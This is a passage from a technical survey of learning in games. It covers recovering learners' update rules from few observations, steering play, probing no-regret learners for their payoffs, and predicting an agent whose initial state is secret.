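Each term is a square multiplied by a probability, so the sum cannot be negative anywhere in the strategy space. Searching for the polynomial and its certificate together is a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. Raising the degree allows more polynomials and more certificates but makes the calculation larger.

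Sakos and colleagues also show that, over any finite horizon, a polynomial of some degree can follow the true dynamics as closely as the analyst likes while nearly satisfying the constraints. The result doesn't specify the degree or guarantee that five observations are enough to identify the polynomial.

### Why five points were enough

For their first test, they started matching pennies at x = 0.25 and y = 0.125 and recorded five points, 0.2 time units apart. They used exact strategies and velocities, fitted polynomials of degree 3 and predicted play up to time 10. SIAR's prediction almost matched the true path. The baseline, SINDy, was accurate only close to the recorded points.

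SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data*, builds a library of candidate terms and keeps the few that seem necessary to fit the data. This works well when the record has many more time points than the library has terms, which *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) describes as the overdetermined case. But a cubic in x and y has ten coefficients, and the record had only five velocities for each player. SINDy also received no information about the game, so the comparison mostly measures how much the constraints help.

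They turn out to be worth nearly everything. The following argument is original. Positive correlation forces the matching player's velocity to change sign at y = ½, so the velocity must equal (2y−1) times some polynomial q that is never negative. If q were positive at x = 0, the player would have to move below zero whenever y was under ½, so q must vanish there. It must vanish at x = 1 for the same reason. A cubic that meets all these requirements has the form

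ẋ = c·x(1−x)(2y−1), with c ≥ 0.

The constraints and the choice of degree 3 reduce ten unknown coefficients to one, which is twice the learning rate. A single exact observation would determine it, provided that x is not 0 or 1 and y is not ½. With degree 5, the constant c becomes a quadratic with six coefficients, and five velocities cannot determine all six unless the constraints narrow them further. The result therefore depends heavily on a degree limit that happened to match the degree of the true rule.

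This also explains what happened when Sakos and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the strategies. They calculated velocities from the differences between successive noisy points, so they needed six points to get five velocities. Recovery improved as they added constraints and became nearly perfect only with both. At that stage, the fit was averaging five noisy velocities per player to estimate one number. They give the noise level as 0.01 without saying whether this is a variance or a standard deviation. It is probably a standard deviation, because a variance of 0.01 would produce velocity errors of about 0.7, which is more than the game's maximum speed of 0.5.

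### Predicting where play ends

A second set of experiments used two-route congestion games with 2 to 10 players, in which a player's cost is the number of players on its route. In equilibrium, half the players take each route. Ten players can split this way in 252 ways, and the task was to predict which one they would reach. Sakos and colleagues fitted SIAR to 100 random trajectories in each setting, again with five points each, and tested every fit from 1,000 new starting points. A prediction counted as correct if it ended within 0.01 of the true resting point.

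Every score was 100% for replicator dynamics and for log-barrier dynamics, a related rule that is not polynomial. The lowest score, 96.1%, came from two players using smooth Q-learning, which adds a pull towards random choice to replicator dynamics. SIAR had to estimate the strength of that pull, called the exploration rate, along with the rest of the equation. Raising the degree from 4 to 5 brought this score to 100%.

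We can infer less about the five observations from these scores than it seems. In this experiment, SIAR also assumed *anonymity*, which means all the players follow the same rule and their identities don't matter. Suppose one player starts out more likely than another to take route A. If their probabilities ever became equal, anonymity would keep them equal from then on, and the same reasoning run backwards means they would have been equal from the start. The first player must therefore remain more likely to take route A. When play settles with half the players on each route, those on route A must be the half that started with the highest probabilities of taking it.

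All smooth anonymous rules that reach one of these equilibria therefore reach the same one. (This argument is also original.) For replicator and log-barrier dynamics, an analyst could have predicted the outcome by ranking the players, without observing how they learn. Q-learning is a somewhat harder test because its players stop short of certainty, and the fit must correctly predict where they stop.

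### Forecasting chaotic play

The most demanding test was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties slightly favour one player. Replicator dynamics can be chaotic in this game, which means that two almost identical starting points lead to completely different play. The Lyapunov time is the time it takes a small gap between them to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The error of SIAR's forecast stayed below 0.01 for at least eight Lyapunov times. A gap grows about 3,000-fold over that period, so the fitted equations must have been very close to the true ones.

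An analyst with realistic measurements could not forecast nearly as far. If the starting strategies are off by 0.01, the forecast becomes useless in under five Lyapunov times, even with perfect equations. Extending the forecast by one Lyapunov time requires measurements 2.7 times as precise, which takes about 7.4 times as many sampled actions.

Good equations remain useful after that. Sakos and colleagues plotted the points where long trajectories cross a chosen surface, and the plots for the true and fitted equations were almost indistinguishable. An analyst can therefore use the fitted equations to predict which patterns of play will occur, but not when.

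### The cost of seeing only actions

A counterpart that sees only actions can estimate a probability p from n actions with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.5, a standard error of 0.01 requires 2,500 actions, so estimating five points at the same precision requires 12,500.

Velocities take many more actions to estimate accurately. Calculating a velocity from two such estimates taken 0.2 time units apart gives a standard error of about 0.07, and the matching player's true speed at the start of the first experiment was only 0.28. Reducing the error to 0.01 at p = 0.5 would take 125,000 actions per point. Spacing the points further apart reduces the noise, but the velocity may then change considerably between them.

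The learner's strategy also keeps changing while the counterpart counts its moves. If the counterpart played Left for 2,500 rounds of the matching game from the first section, a learner that started with a 50% probability of Left would stay within one percentage point of it only if its learning rate were below about 0.000016. The learning rate in that section was 0.1. The counterpart could keep the strategy nearly constant by alternating Left and Right, but it would then learn only the strategy at that point, not the velocity.

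A population avoids this problem because 2,500 drivers supply 2,500 actions at once. Running 2,500 copies of a software learner with identical experience would also avoid it. With a single learner, the equation is also only an approximation. SIAR assumes that players respond to each other's probabilities, but a real opponent responds to the moves it happens to see. Its path stays close to the predicted one only if its learning rate is small.

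A counterpart that relies on the constraints doesn't need to measure velocities. In matching pennies it needs only c, which it can estimate from the total change in the learner's log-odds over the run. Between times 0 and 1 in the first experiment, the matching player's probability of Heads falls from 25% to about 10%. If the counterpart is the other player and knows its own strategy throughout, estimating c to within 5% takes about 5,300 sampled actions at the start and as many at the end. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes versions of SINDy that also use averages over stretches of data instead of velocities at single moments.

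A counterpart facing one learner whose rule it knows could reach the same relative precision with far fewer than 10,600 actions. In the matching game, it would need a little over 900 rounds if it probed at the most informative payoff difference.

### When the assumptions are false

The equation ẋ = f(x) implies that players move the same way whenever they return to the same strategies, but many learners don't. A belief learner with perfect memory averages over everything it has seen, so each new experience counts for less. With the same strategies and payoffs, it moves about half as fast after 200 rounds as after 100, and no f(x) can reproduce both speeds. Five points from a short run would not reveal this slowdown, because the speed hardly changes during the run. The fitted equation would match those points very well but overestimate the speed of learning in a long forecast. Salmon's subjects,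 who changed their decision rules during the experiment, would cause the same problem less predictably.

False constraints are worse, because more data cannot correct them. The belief-type learner from the previous section keeps 80% of its log-odds each round and adds 0.2 when Left wins. If it currently plays Left 90% of the time and Left wins again, its probability of Left falls to 88%, because it loses more log-odds than it gains. This moves it towards the worse action, which violates the positive correlation constraint. SIAR would therefore exclude the true rule and return the best of the remaining, incorrect rules.

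Sakos and colleagues handle this kind of behaviour in Q-learning by adding a reward for randomness to the payoff in the constraint. The same change would work for the forgetful learner, since its forgetting has the same effect as exploration, but the analyst has to know that the change is needed.

The constraint also requires knowledge of the payoffs. Sakos and colleagues suggest asking the players beforehand, but an opponent is unlikely to answer truthfully. In matching pennies, positive correlation depends only on which outcome the learner prefers, so the counterpart can apply the constraint without knowing the size of the payoffs. Without that size, however, it cannot separate the learning rate from the stakes. In larger games, it would first have to estimate the payoffs.

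### Steering play with the fitted equations

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) uses SIAR to control players. A planner adds small random payments to the payoffs, watches how the players respond and fits an equation that includes the payments. It then calculates a sequence of payments that should bring the players close to a target at low cost. It makes the first payment, observes the new strategies and calculates again. Frequent observation matters because the proven bound on forecast error grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

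They compared SIAR with SINDy and with a small neural network. They penalised the network for violating the same constraints, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives the average distance from the target probabilities at the end of the run.

| Game | SIAR | Neural network | SINDy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 100 starting points | 0.0002 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Stag hunt, 50 payoff tables | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
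| Matching pennies, 100 starting points | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Chaotic rock-paper-scissors, 100 starting points | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Stag hunt is a coordination game with a good equilibrium and a safe one, and the planner tried to bring the players to the good one. Four observations were enough when the payoffs were fixed. SIAR did much worse when the payoffs varied, though still better than the other methods. In matching pennies, where the players followed log-barrier dynamics, SIAR had a smaller lead over the neural network, with 50 observations. Eleven observations were enough in the chaotic game, which the planner could steer because it never had to forecast far ahead.

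Canyakmaz and colleagues still assume that the payoffs are known and that the players' mixed strategies can be observed. Their planner can also pay the players directly, whereas a counterpart inside the game can change the learner's payoffs only through its own moves.

### When the payoffs change

A vector field fitted in one game combines the learning rule with that game's payoffs. In matching pennies, the factor 2y−1 describes both how the opponent plays and how much better Heads is than Tails, so the data cannot show which of the two the learner responds to. This matters if the payoffs change.

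In *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models under some payoffs and tested them under others. Their model separates the incentive to move, which comes from the payoffs, from the response to that incentive, which is determined by a cost of moving learned from the data. Three-action games like rock-paper-scissors had only two versions, the usual one and one with every winner and loser reversed, so the models had to predict play in a version they had never seen. Over whole trajectories, SIAR's typical error was 0.31, compared with 0.15 for a general-purpose neural model and 0.02 for their model.

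SIAR was given the payoffs but was used on a task it was not designed for. The simulated populations also followed replicator dynamics, which the winning model includes as a special case. Even so, the result suggests that a counterpart that fits a learner's equations in one game should not assume they will carry over to another. Wang and colleagues prove that their forecasts carry over to new payoffs when the training payoffs cover the directions in which the new ones push the players, a requirement much like persistent excitation.

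They also used real data, the shares of 15 content categories among trending YouTube videos in 10 countries on 122 dates. The payoffs were not visible in this data, so they had to construct substitutes from user engagement. Their model made better predictions for the countries left out of training than the alternatives did.

Someone who only wants to influence learners may not need their equations. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies a mediator that tries to guide very large populations without knowing their rewards. The mediator pays the agents to explore, learns about the game from what they do, and steers them towards the behaviour it wants. The average gap between actual and desired behaviour shrinks towards zero over time, and the proof assumes only that the agents have low regret, whatever learning rule they use.

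## Probing a no-regret learner for its payoffs

A mediator that can pay learners may be able to guide them without knowing their payoffs. This is harder for a counterpart that can influence a learner only through its own moves. Zhang and colleagues ask whether such a counterpart, which knows its own payoffs but not the learner's, can find out enough during play to do about as well as if it had known both. It can't if it knows only that the learner has low regret, but a few rounds may be enough if it also knows how the learner updates. All their results assume that the counterpart sees the learner's mixed strategy every round.

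### Two games that look the same

The impossibility proof uses a very small game. The counterpart chooses Top or Bottom while the learner chooses Left or Right. The counterpart knows its own payoffs, but the learner's could come from either of two tables. Each cell below gives the payoff when the learner plays Left, followed by the payoff when it plays Right. (The proof uses any small positive number where the table has 0.1.)

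| Counterpart's move | Counterpart's payoff | Learner's payoff in Game 1 | Learner's payoff in Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The counterpart does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Left. In Game 1, the learner gets a higher payoff from Right than from Left, whichever move the counterpart makes. In Game 2, the learner's best response is Left to Top and Right to Bottom.

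*Regret* is the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. Suppose in Game 2 the counterpart plays Top 60 times and Bottom 40 times, while the learner always plays Right. The learner earns 40, but always playing Left would have earned 60, so its regret is 20. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

The counterpart's *Stackelberg value* is the best average payoff it can get by committing to one mixed strategy to which the learner best-responds. In Game 1 this is 0.1, from always playing Bottom. In Game 2 the counterpart can play Top slightly more than half the time, which makes Left the learner's best response. The counterpart then earns 1 whenever it plays Bottom, which is almost half the time, so its Stackelberg value is 0.5.

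Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that, under mild conditions, a counterpart that knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. Both games meet these conditions, so the counterpart could do this in either game if it knew which one it was playing.

### Why low regret is not enough to go on

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any strategy the counterpart uses, there is a no-regret learner against which the counterpart earns less than its Stackelberg value, by a constant amount per round, in at least one of the two games.

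Suppose the learner plays Right in every round. In Game 1 this is its best action, and a counterpart that wants to earn 0.1 per round has to play Bottom almost always. In Game 2 the counterpart sees the same moves, so it again plays Bottom almost always. This makes Right the learner's best action in Game 2 as well, so the learner has almost no regret. But the counterpart earns about 0.1 per round when it could have earned 0.5.

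The counterpart could try to find out which game it is in by playing Top for a while, since in Game 2 the learner would do better to answer with Left. But the learner can ignore any test that takes up a vanishing share of the game and still be no-regret. If the test took up a fixed share, the counterpart would lose a constant amount per round on average in Game 1.

Always playing Right is not a no-regret algorithm in Game 2, because a counterpart that always played Top would make the learner lose a point every round. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a safeguard. The learner adds up how much the counterpart would have sacrificed by playing Top if this were Game 1, and switches to an ordinary learning algorithm if the total passes √(T·g(T)), where g(T) bounds this counterpart's total shortfall in Game 1. The threshold grows more slowly than T, so the learner's regret does too. The counterpart's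 own strategy rarely triggers the switch, because its expected sacrifice is much smaller than the threshold, so the learner in Game 2 can usually keep imitating a learner in Game 1.

The proof fixes the counterpart's strategy first and then builds a learner around g(T), a property of that strategy. A counterpart that knew the learner's threshold could play Top until the learner switched, and then see whether it moved towards Left. The counterpart's total loss would still be small compared with the length of a long game. But this strategy has a larger shortfall in Game 1, so applying the proof to it gives another learner with a higher threshold. The theorem therefore rules out a single probing strategy that works against every no-regret learner, but it doesn't show that any particular learner can hide its payoffs from every counterpart.

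### How much the counterpart needs to know

The counterpart doesn't need the learner's exact payoffs. Let B be the learner's payoff matrix, with a row for each of the counterpart's moves and a column for each of the learner's. A second matrix B′ produces the same best responses if

B = cB′ + μ1ᵀ,

where c is a positive number, μ is a list with one number per row, and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. In words, one can multiply all the learner's payoffs by the same positive factor and add a bonus to each row without changing what the learner prefers. The bonus cancels out, as it did for the belief-type learner. Tripling the learner's payoffs in Game 2 and then adding 5 to both payoffs in the Top row would leave it preferring Left exactly when the counterpart plays Top more than half the time.

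Zhang and colleagues call such matrices equivalent. They prove that any record with low regret under one matrix also has low regret under an equivalent one. So for every low-regret learner with payoffs B, some low-regret learner with payoffs B′ makes the same moves, and a counterpart that doesn't know the algorithm cannot tell the two apart. This does not hurt the counterpart, because both learners have the same best responses and give it the same Stackelberg value.

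The counterpart also doesn't need to know the learner's best responses perfectly, but it does need a safety margin. At the Stackelberg strategy the learner is usually indifferent between two actions, so it could choose the one that is worse for the counterpart without reducing its own payoff. In Game 2 the counterpart should play Top with probability ½ + d for some small d. A larger d reduces the counterpart's payoff in every round, but with a smaller d the learner loses less by playing Right.

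Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and the learner's total regret is at most 1,000. Each time the learner plays Right it gives up 2d, so it can do this at most 500/d times. Each time costs the counterpart about 0.45, and the margin itself costs d in every round. The total cost is lowest when d is about 0.015. The counterpart then loses at most about 30,000 points out of a possible 500,000 and earns roughly 0.47 per round. (This calculation, and every other one in this section for which no source is named, is original.)

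In general, if f(T) bounds the learner's regret, the best margin gives a total loss of order √(T·f(T)). Zhang and colleagues show that a counterpart that commits to one mixed strategy cannot improve on this order against every such learner, even if it knows B. If the counterpart has to estimate B, any error adds a loss proportional to its size.

### Binary search for the point of indifference

The counterpart can estimate best responses very quickly if the learner has two actions and always moves towards the one that would have given it a higher payoff against the counterpart's last mixed strategy. Zhang and colleagues call such a learning rule an ascent algorithm. Exponential weights is one example.

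Suppose the learner's payoff for answering Top with Left is 2 instead of 1, with everything else as in Game 2. The learner then prefers Left when the counterpart plays Top with probability above ⅓, but the counterpart doesn't know this. The counterpart first plays Top with probability ½ and sees the learner's probability of Left rise in the next round, so the point of indifference is below ½. It then tries ¼, and the learner moves towards Right. A probe at ⅜ moves the learner towards Left again. Each probe takes two rounds, one to make the move and one to see the reaction, and halves the interval that contains the point of indifference. Ten probes take 20 rounds and narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024. The counterpart also needs four rounds at the beginning to check that the learner's preference changes between pure Top and pure Bottom.

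If the learner has two actions and the counterpart has m moves, the counterpart can run a separate search on each pair of its moves, or m(m−1)/2 searches in all. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar method works when the learner has three or more actions.

The search relies on the direction of each reaction, so a learner that sometimes moves the wrong way would mislead it. The belief-type learner that forgets 20% of its log-odds each round moves the wrong way when it is nearly certain of the better action. Certainty also causes a problem for the test as written, because Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learner prefers Right if the probability of Left doesn't rise. A learner that already plays Left with probability 1 cannot raise it, so the counterpart would first have to make the learner less certain.

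Seeing only actions makes the search much slower. Near the point of indifference the two actions have almost the same payoff, so the learner hardly reacts. If the counterpart is within 0.001 of the right probability and the learner uses exponential weights with η = 0.1, one round changes the learner's log-odds by about 0.0003. Detecting such a small change by comparing action frequencies before and after it would take tens of millions of observations. It is better for the counterpart to repeat the same mixture and let the changes add up. After 10,000 rounds the learner's log-odds will have moved by about 3, enough to raise the probability of one action from 50% to about 95%. Each further halving of the interval doubles the time needed, so the time grows in proportion to the precision rather than to its logarithm.

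### Recovering the payoff matrix row by row

A counterpart that knows the learner's update rule in more detail can measure the size of each reaction as well as its direction. *Mirror ascent* is a family of rules in which the learner chooses its next mixed strategy to maximize its payoff against the counterpart's latest move, minus a penalty for moving away from its current strategy. A function called the regularizer sets the penalty, and the step size sets its weight. Mirror ascent becomes exponential weights when the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

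As in the matching game, exponential weights changes the log-odds between two actions by η times the difference in their payoffs against the counterpart's last move. The counterpart can therefore learn the payoff differences in each row of B by playing Top and then Bottom. With η = 0.1, the log-odds of Left rise by 0.1 after a Top in Game 2 but fall by 0.01 in Game 1, so the counterpart can tell the two games apart after one move. If it knew only that the learner has low regret, no strategy would let it do so reliably.

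The same method works for any number of actions and takes two rounds per row when there is no noise. It cannot recover a bonus paid across a whole row, but the counterpart does not need it. The penalty must become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, as it does for exponential weights. Otherwise the learner can drop an action completely, and the counterpart can no longer infer that action's payoff from changes in its probability.

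Zhang and colleagues assume that the counterpart knows the step size η, but steering does not require this if η is constant. A counterpart that reads the log-odds changes without dividing by η recovers ηB plus row bonuses, which is equivalent to B. It cannot separate the step size from the stakes, but it can still find the Stackelberg strategy.

### What noise costs each side

Zhang and colleagues also allow noise in the updates. Each round, the learner reacts to its true payoffs plus a random error for each action. The errors may come from the environment, or the learner may add them to stop information leaking. They are independent across rounds, have mean zero, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

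The counterpart responds by repeating each move and averaging the reactions. With m moves for the counterpart and n actions for the learner, it can estimate every entry to within *a*, with probability at least 1 − δ, by probing each row for

k = (2R²/a²) ln(2mn/δ)

rounds. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of probes. In the theorem, the permitted error a is g(T)/T, where g(T) is now any function that grows more slowly than T, so that the error vanishes in long games. (This is a different use of g from the one in the impossibility proof.) The number of probes per row becomes

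k = 2R²(T/g(T))² ln(2mn/δ).

After probing, the counterpart commits to the Stackelberg strategy for its estimated matrix, with a safety margin. Its total shortfall is at most of order

√(T·f(T)) + g(T) + (T/g(T))².

The first term comes from the margin, the second from errors in the estimate and the third from the rounds spent probing. Zhang and colleagues treat R as a constant and leave it out of this expression. Probing takes a vanishing share of the game only when g(T) grows faster than √T. They state that growing at least as fast as √T is enough, but if g(T) is exactly √T, the number of probes is proportional to T.

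Putting R back in shows how much noise this method can tolerate, though this is an inference from upper bounds, not a published theorem. The counterpart needs R²(T/g)² to grow more slowly than T, so g must grow faster than R√T. For the estimation error to vanish, g must also grow more slowly than T. Both conditions can hold only if R grows more slowly than √T. The best compromise is g = (RT)^(2/3), which makes the probing and estimation costs both of order (RT)^(2/3). These costs reach order T when R reaches order √T.

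Noise also makes the learner learn less well. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the standard regret bound, A/η + CηT, for a broad family of learners that includes exponential weights. Here η is the step size, and A and C are constants that depend on the game and the learner. The second term comes from overreacting to individual rounds, so C grows with the square of the noise. If the learner chooses η to minimise the bound, the bound is of order R√T for large R. It stays sublinear only if R grows more slowly than √T, which is the same limit as for the counterpart's probing. On these two bounds alone, a learner with enough noise to defeat the averaging method in arbitrarily long games would also lose its no-regret guarantee.

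The results differ when the game has a fixed length. The table assumes a million rounds, two actions for each player, and payoffs between 0 and 1 for the learner. The counterpart wants a 95% chance of estimating every payoff difference with an error of at most 0.1 per action. The learner uses exponential weights with the best step size for its noise level.

| Noise scale R | Rounds the method spends probing | Upper bound on the learner's expected regret per round |
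|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 99,000 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 812,000 | 0.017 |
| 70 | 9.9 million | 0.058 |

With R = 20, the counterpart would still be probing after four-fifths of the game, while the learner would lose at most 0.017 per round. Although the square root of T is 1,000 here, the constants in the formula mean that probing would take the whole game at an R of about 22. Noise can therefore give a learner useful protection in a single game of known length, at least against this method.

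A cleverer counterpart might need far fewer probes. If it knows that the learner has one of the two payoff tables above, it only has to find out whether Top makes the learner prefer Left or Right. With normally distributed noise, about 18R² plays of Top are enough to decide with a 5% chance of error. That is about 7,200 rounds for R = 20 and 88,000 for R = 70, where the general method would need almost ten million.

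For the same reason, the agreement between the two √T limits doesn't prove that noise cannot help. The counterpart's limit comes from one method of probing, and the learner's comes from a worst-case bound on its losses. A proof would need a lower bound on what the learner loses by hiding its payoffs. No such bound could cover all no-regret learners, since the learner in the impossibility proof hides its payoffs without noise and still has sublinear regret. The calculation also covers only noise that is independent from round to round and enters the learner's updates. Noise in the learner's displayed choices, for example, has a different effect.

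Experiments by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis suggest that noise may also reduce what a fully informed counterpart can gain. In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy that alternates between moves reliably profits against a learner that sees what all its actions would have earned. When the learner saw only the payoff of the action it took, and so had to rely on noisy estimates, the median profit over 500 runs of 5,000 rounds was close to zero, and results varied widely between runs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis do not know whether the noise eliminates the average profit or only makes it hard to detect, though they lean towards the latter.

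### When a long memory hides the payoffs

A counterpart cannot see small changes in a learner's probabilities, so it often has to wait until the learner settles on a best response. The length of the wait depends on how the learner uses past rounds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) constructs games in which a counterpart can learn its Stackelberg strategy in polynomially many rounds against one class of learners, but needs exponentially many against a learner from another class.

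The counterpart has M moves, and the learner has a primary and a secondary reply to each. The primary reply gives the counterpart a positive payoff, which is larger for higher-numbered moves, and the secondary reply gives it zero. The learner strictly prefers the primary reply for some moves and the secondary reply for others, and gets a payoff of 1 from the one it prefers. The counterpart therefore wants to find the highest-numbered move for which the learner prefers the primary reply.

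The learner also has a safety action for every pair of moves, which gives the learner a payoff of ⅔ against either move in the pair and gives the counterpart nothing. Exponential weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are *mean-based* learners, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is far below the best. Suppose the counterpart plays move 1 a hundred times, then tests move 2 by playing it a hundred times. The learner's preferred reply to move 2 now has a total of 100, but the safety action for the pair has about 133. The preferred reply has the higher total only once the counterpart has played move 2 more than 200 times.

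The counterpart therefore has to play each new move more than twice as often as any earlier one to test it. Testing all M moves this way takes at least about 2^M rounds, which is more than a billion for 30 moves. Brown and colleagues prove that, against a particular mean-based learner, every strategy needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with M. This learner does not depend on the counterpart's strategy, unlike the one in the impossibility proof by Zhang and colleagues.

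A *no-swap-regret* learner has the stronger guarantee that it could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another in every round in which it played the first. When the counterpart plays move 2 repeatedly, the learner loses ⅓ relative to its preferred reply each time it uses the safety action. These losses soon reach the limit its guarantee allows, and it has to show which reply it prefers. The counterpart can go through its moves one by one in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with M, so this learner is much easier to probe here than one with the weaker guarantee.

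A learner that forgets helps the counterpart in a similar way. A learner with low *adaptive regret*, such as online gradient descent, has low regret over every stretch of the game, so it cannot keep choosing a move just because that move did well over a long history. Brown and colleagues show that when every relevant best response occurs across more than a tiny region of mixed strategies, the number of rounds needed against such learners is polynomial in the number of best responses the counterpart has to observe.

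They also give an upper bound for any learner whose regret stays low throughout the game. The counterpart plays until the overall frequencies of its moves match the mixture it wants to test, then waits for the learner's best response to appear. This may take exponentially many rounds, because each test has to outweigh all the earlier rounds. The bound is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues, because their learner can ignore a long run of Tops at the start of Game 2, so its regret is low by the end but not throughout.

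Exponential weights takes exponentially long to probe here, but only two rounds per row in the method of Zhang and colleagues, because Brown and colleagues use a modified version that rounds its probabilities. An action whose total payoff is too far behind the best gets a probability of exactly zero, so the counterpart cannot infer its payoff, even from the learner's mixed strategy. Without the rounding, a counterpart that could measure tiny probabilities could use them to work out the payoff differences in about 2M rounds. In this game, rounding hides far more than the independent noise analysed above, and the learner keeps its guarantee, with regret of roughly order √t after t rounds.

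### Exploiting a learner whose rule and payoffs are known

If probing succeeds and the counterpart knows the learner's payoffs, rule and step size, it can find its Stackelberg strategy by solving one small linear program for each of the learner's actions. Brown and colleagues point out that in some games the counterpart can beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round if it keeps changing its play to exploit a mean-based learner's slow reactions.

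Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, show that finding the counterpart's best sequence of moves against a no-regret learner can be computationally infeasible. The learner uses exponential weights, and the counterpart knows both payoff matrices and the step size. They prove that, unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm running in time polynomial in the number of rounds T can always find a sequence whose total payoff is within cT of the best possible. The result holds even when the number of actions grows only as a small power of T and the learner changes very slowly.

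The proof turns a travelling-salesman problem into a game. Each of the counterpart's moves represents a road between two cities, and each road has a value of 1 or 2. The counterpart earns a road's value when the learner is playing that road and the counterpart plays either the same road or the next one on the route. Because the learner reacts slowly, the counterpart has to play each road many times before moving on. If the counterpart enters or leaves the same city too often, the learner switches to actions that give it nothing for the rest of the game. The counterpart's best plan is therefore close to a tour of all the cities along the most valuable roads, and finding such a tour is known to be hard.

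This result has limited practical significance. The constant in the proof is very small, so the proof only rules out efficient algorithms that guarantee more than about 99.9% of the best payoff. An efficient algorithm that always earned 99% would be consistent with it. The hard games are also specially built. Assos and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm by Guo and Mu for games in which each player has two actions, and another by Masoumian and Wright for learners with a short memory.

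In zero-sum games, the counterpart has less to gain. It can infer the learner's payoffs from its own, and its Stackelberg value is the amount it can guarantee itself against any opponent. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis study how much more it can earn over T rounds against a known learner with a constant step size η. If some of the learner's actions do worse than others against the counterpart's safest strategy, the counterpart can earn an extra total of order 1/η by playing that strategy while the learner abandons those actions. In almost all large random games, it can earn an extra total of order ηT by alternating its moves. The learner minimizes the larger of these amounts by setting η near 1/√T, which leaves the counterpart an extra total of order √T, or almost nothing per round when T is large.

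These gains assume a counterpart that knows everything about the learner in advance. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis conjecture that a counterpart that knows the learner's rule and step size but not its payoffs could recover most of the gain after a short period of probing. They also expect that a counterpart that knows the payoffs but has only a short list of possible rules and step sizes would need few extra rounds to identify the right rule and step size. Neither conjecture has a proof yet.

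## Predicting an agent whose starting state is secret

A counterpart with a list of possible rules and learning rates may be able to predict the learner's next move without finding the right one. It only needs the candidates that still fit the record to predict the same move. Naor and Rothblum (2006), in *Learning to Impersonate*, prove that a counterpart with unlimited computing power can reach this point with any learner on the list, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

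The setting comes from cryptography. Bob proves his identity to Alice with a secret key that they share. Eve knows the program Bob runs and sees every message he sends, but she doesn't know the key. The problem is to determine how long she has to watch before she can imitate his next message well enough to fool Alice. In each round, Bob's program takes the public record, his private state and some fresh random numbers, and produces a message and a new private state. His behaviour can change from round to round as much as the program allows.

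For a learner in a game, the secret is its rule, its learning rate and its initial values. Suppose the counterpart has narrowed these down to four rules, 16 rates and 16 sets of initial values. The set S of possible secrets then has 1,024 members, so specifying the secret takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The counterpart plays the role of Eve, and its moves correspond to the challenges that Naor and Rothblum allow Alice to send to Bob.

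The counterpart chooses when to stop watching and then gives a probability for each possible next move. Its error is the *statistical distance* between its probabilities and those that someone who knew the starting secret would give. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With two actions, it is the absolute difference in the probability of Left. The counterpart's error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

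### Either predict the next move or learn from it

At the start of each round, the counterpart weights every candidate by its probability given the record so far. It then looks for a group of candidates whose total weight is at least 1 − δ/2 and whose predictions for the next move all lie within ε of one another. If it finds such a group, it stops and uses any member's prediction. The true learner belongs to the group with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and if it does, the prediction used is within ε of the true learner's.

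If there is no such group, the candidates disagree, so the next move helps separate them. Naor and Rothblum measure the remaining uncertainty by its *entropy*, which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely candidates and zero when one is left. They prove that seeing the next move lowers the entropy by at least ε²δ/32 on average.

In the matching game, suppose the counterpart thinks that learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely. When the payoff difference m is 0, both rates give the same prediction, so the counterpart can match an observer who knows the rate, but it learns nothing from the move. When m is 10, the predictions are 73% and 88%. With ε = δ = 0.1, these are too far apart for the method to stop, but the next move removes about 0.026 of the counterpart's 1 bit of uncertainty on average. The general guarantee is only about 0.00003 bits. (This calculation, and every other one in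 this section for which no source is named, is original.)

A single move can also raise the entropy. A counterpart that is nearly sure of one candidate becomes less sure when the learner does something that candidate made unlikely. Naor and Rothblum therefore prove that a quantity with a steady average fall reaches zero in reasonable time even if it sometimes rises. The entropy starts at no more than log|S|, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the counterpart stops within

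64 log|S| / (ε²δ²)

rounds. It can fail by not stopping in time or by choosing a group that excludes the true learner, and the two chances add up to at most δ.

### How many rounds it takes

This upper bound is O(log|S|/(ε²δ²)). Naor and Rothblum also prove a lower bound of Ω(1/δ + log|S|/ε), so some agents require at least a constant multiple of that many rounds. For 1,024 candidates and ε = δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 100,000 rounds and the lower bound is 110, ignoring constants. Including the upper bound's constant of 64 raises it to 6.4 million.

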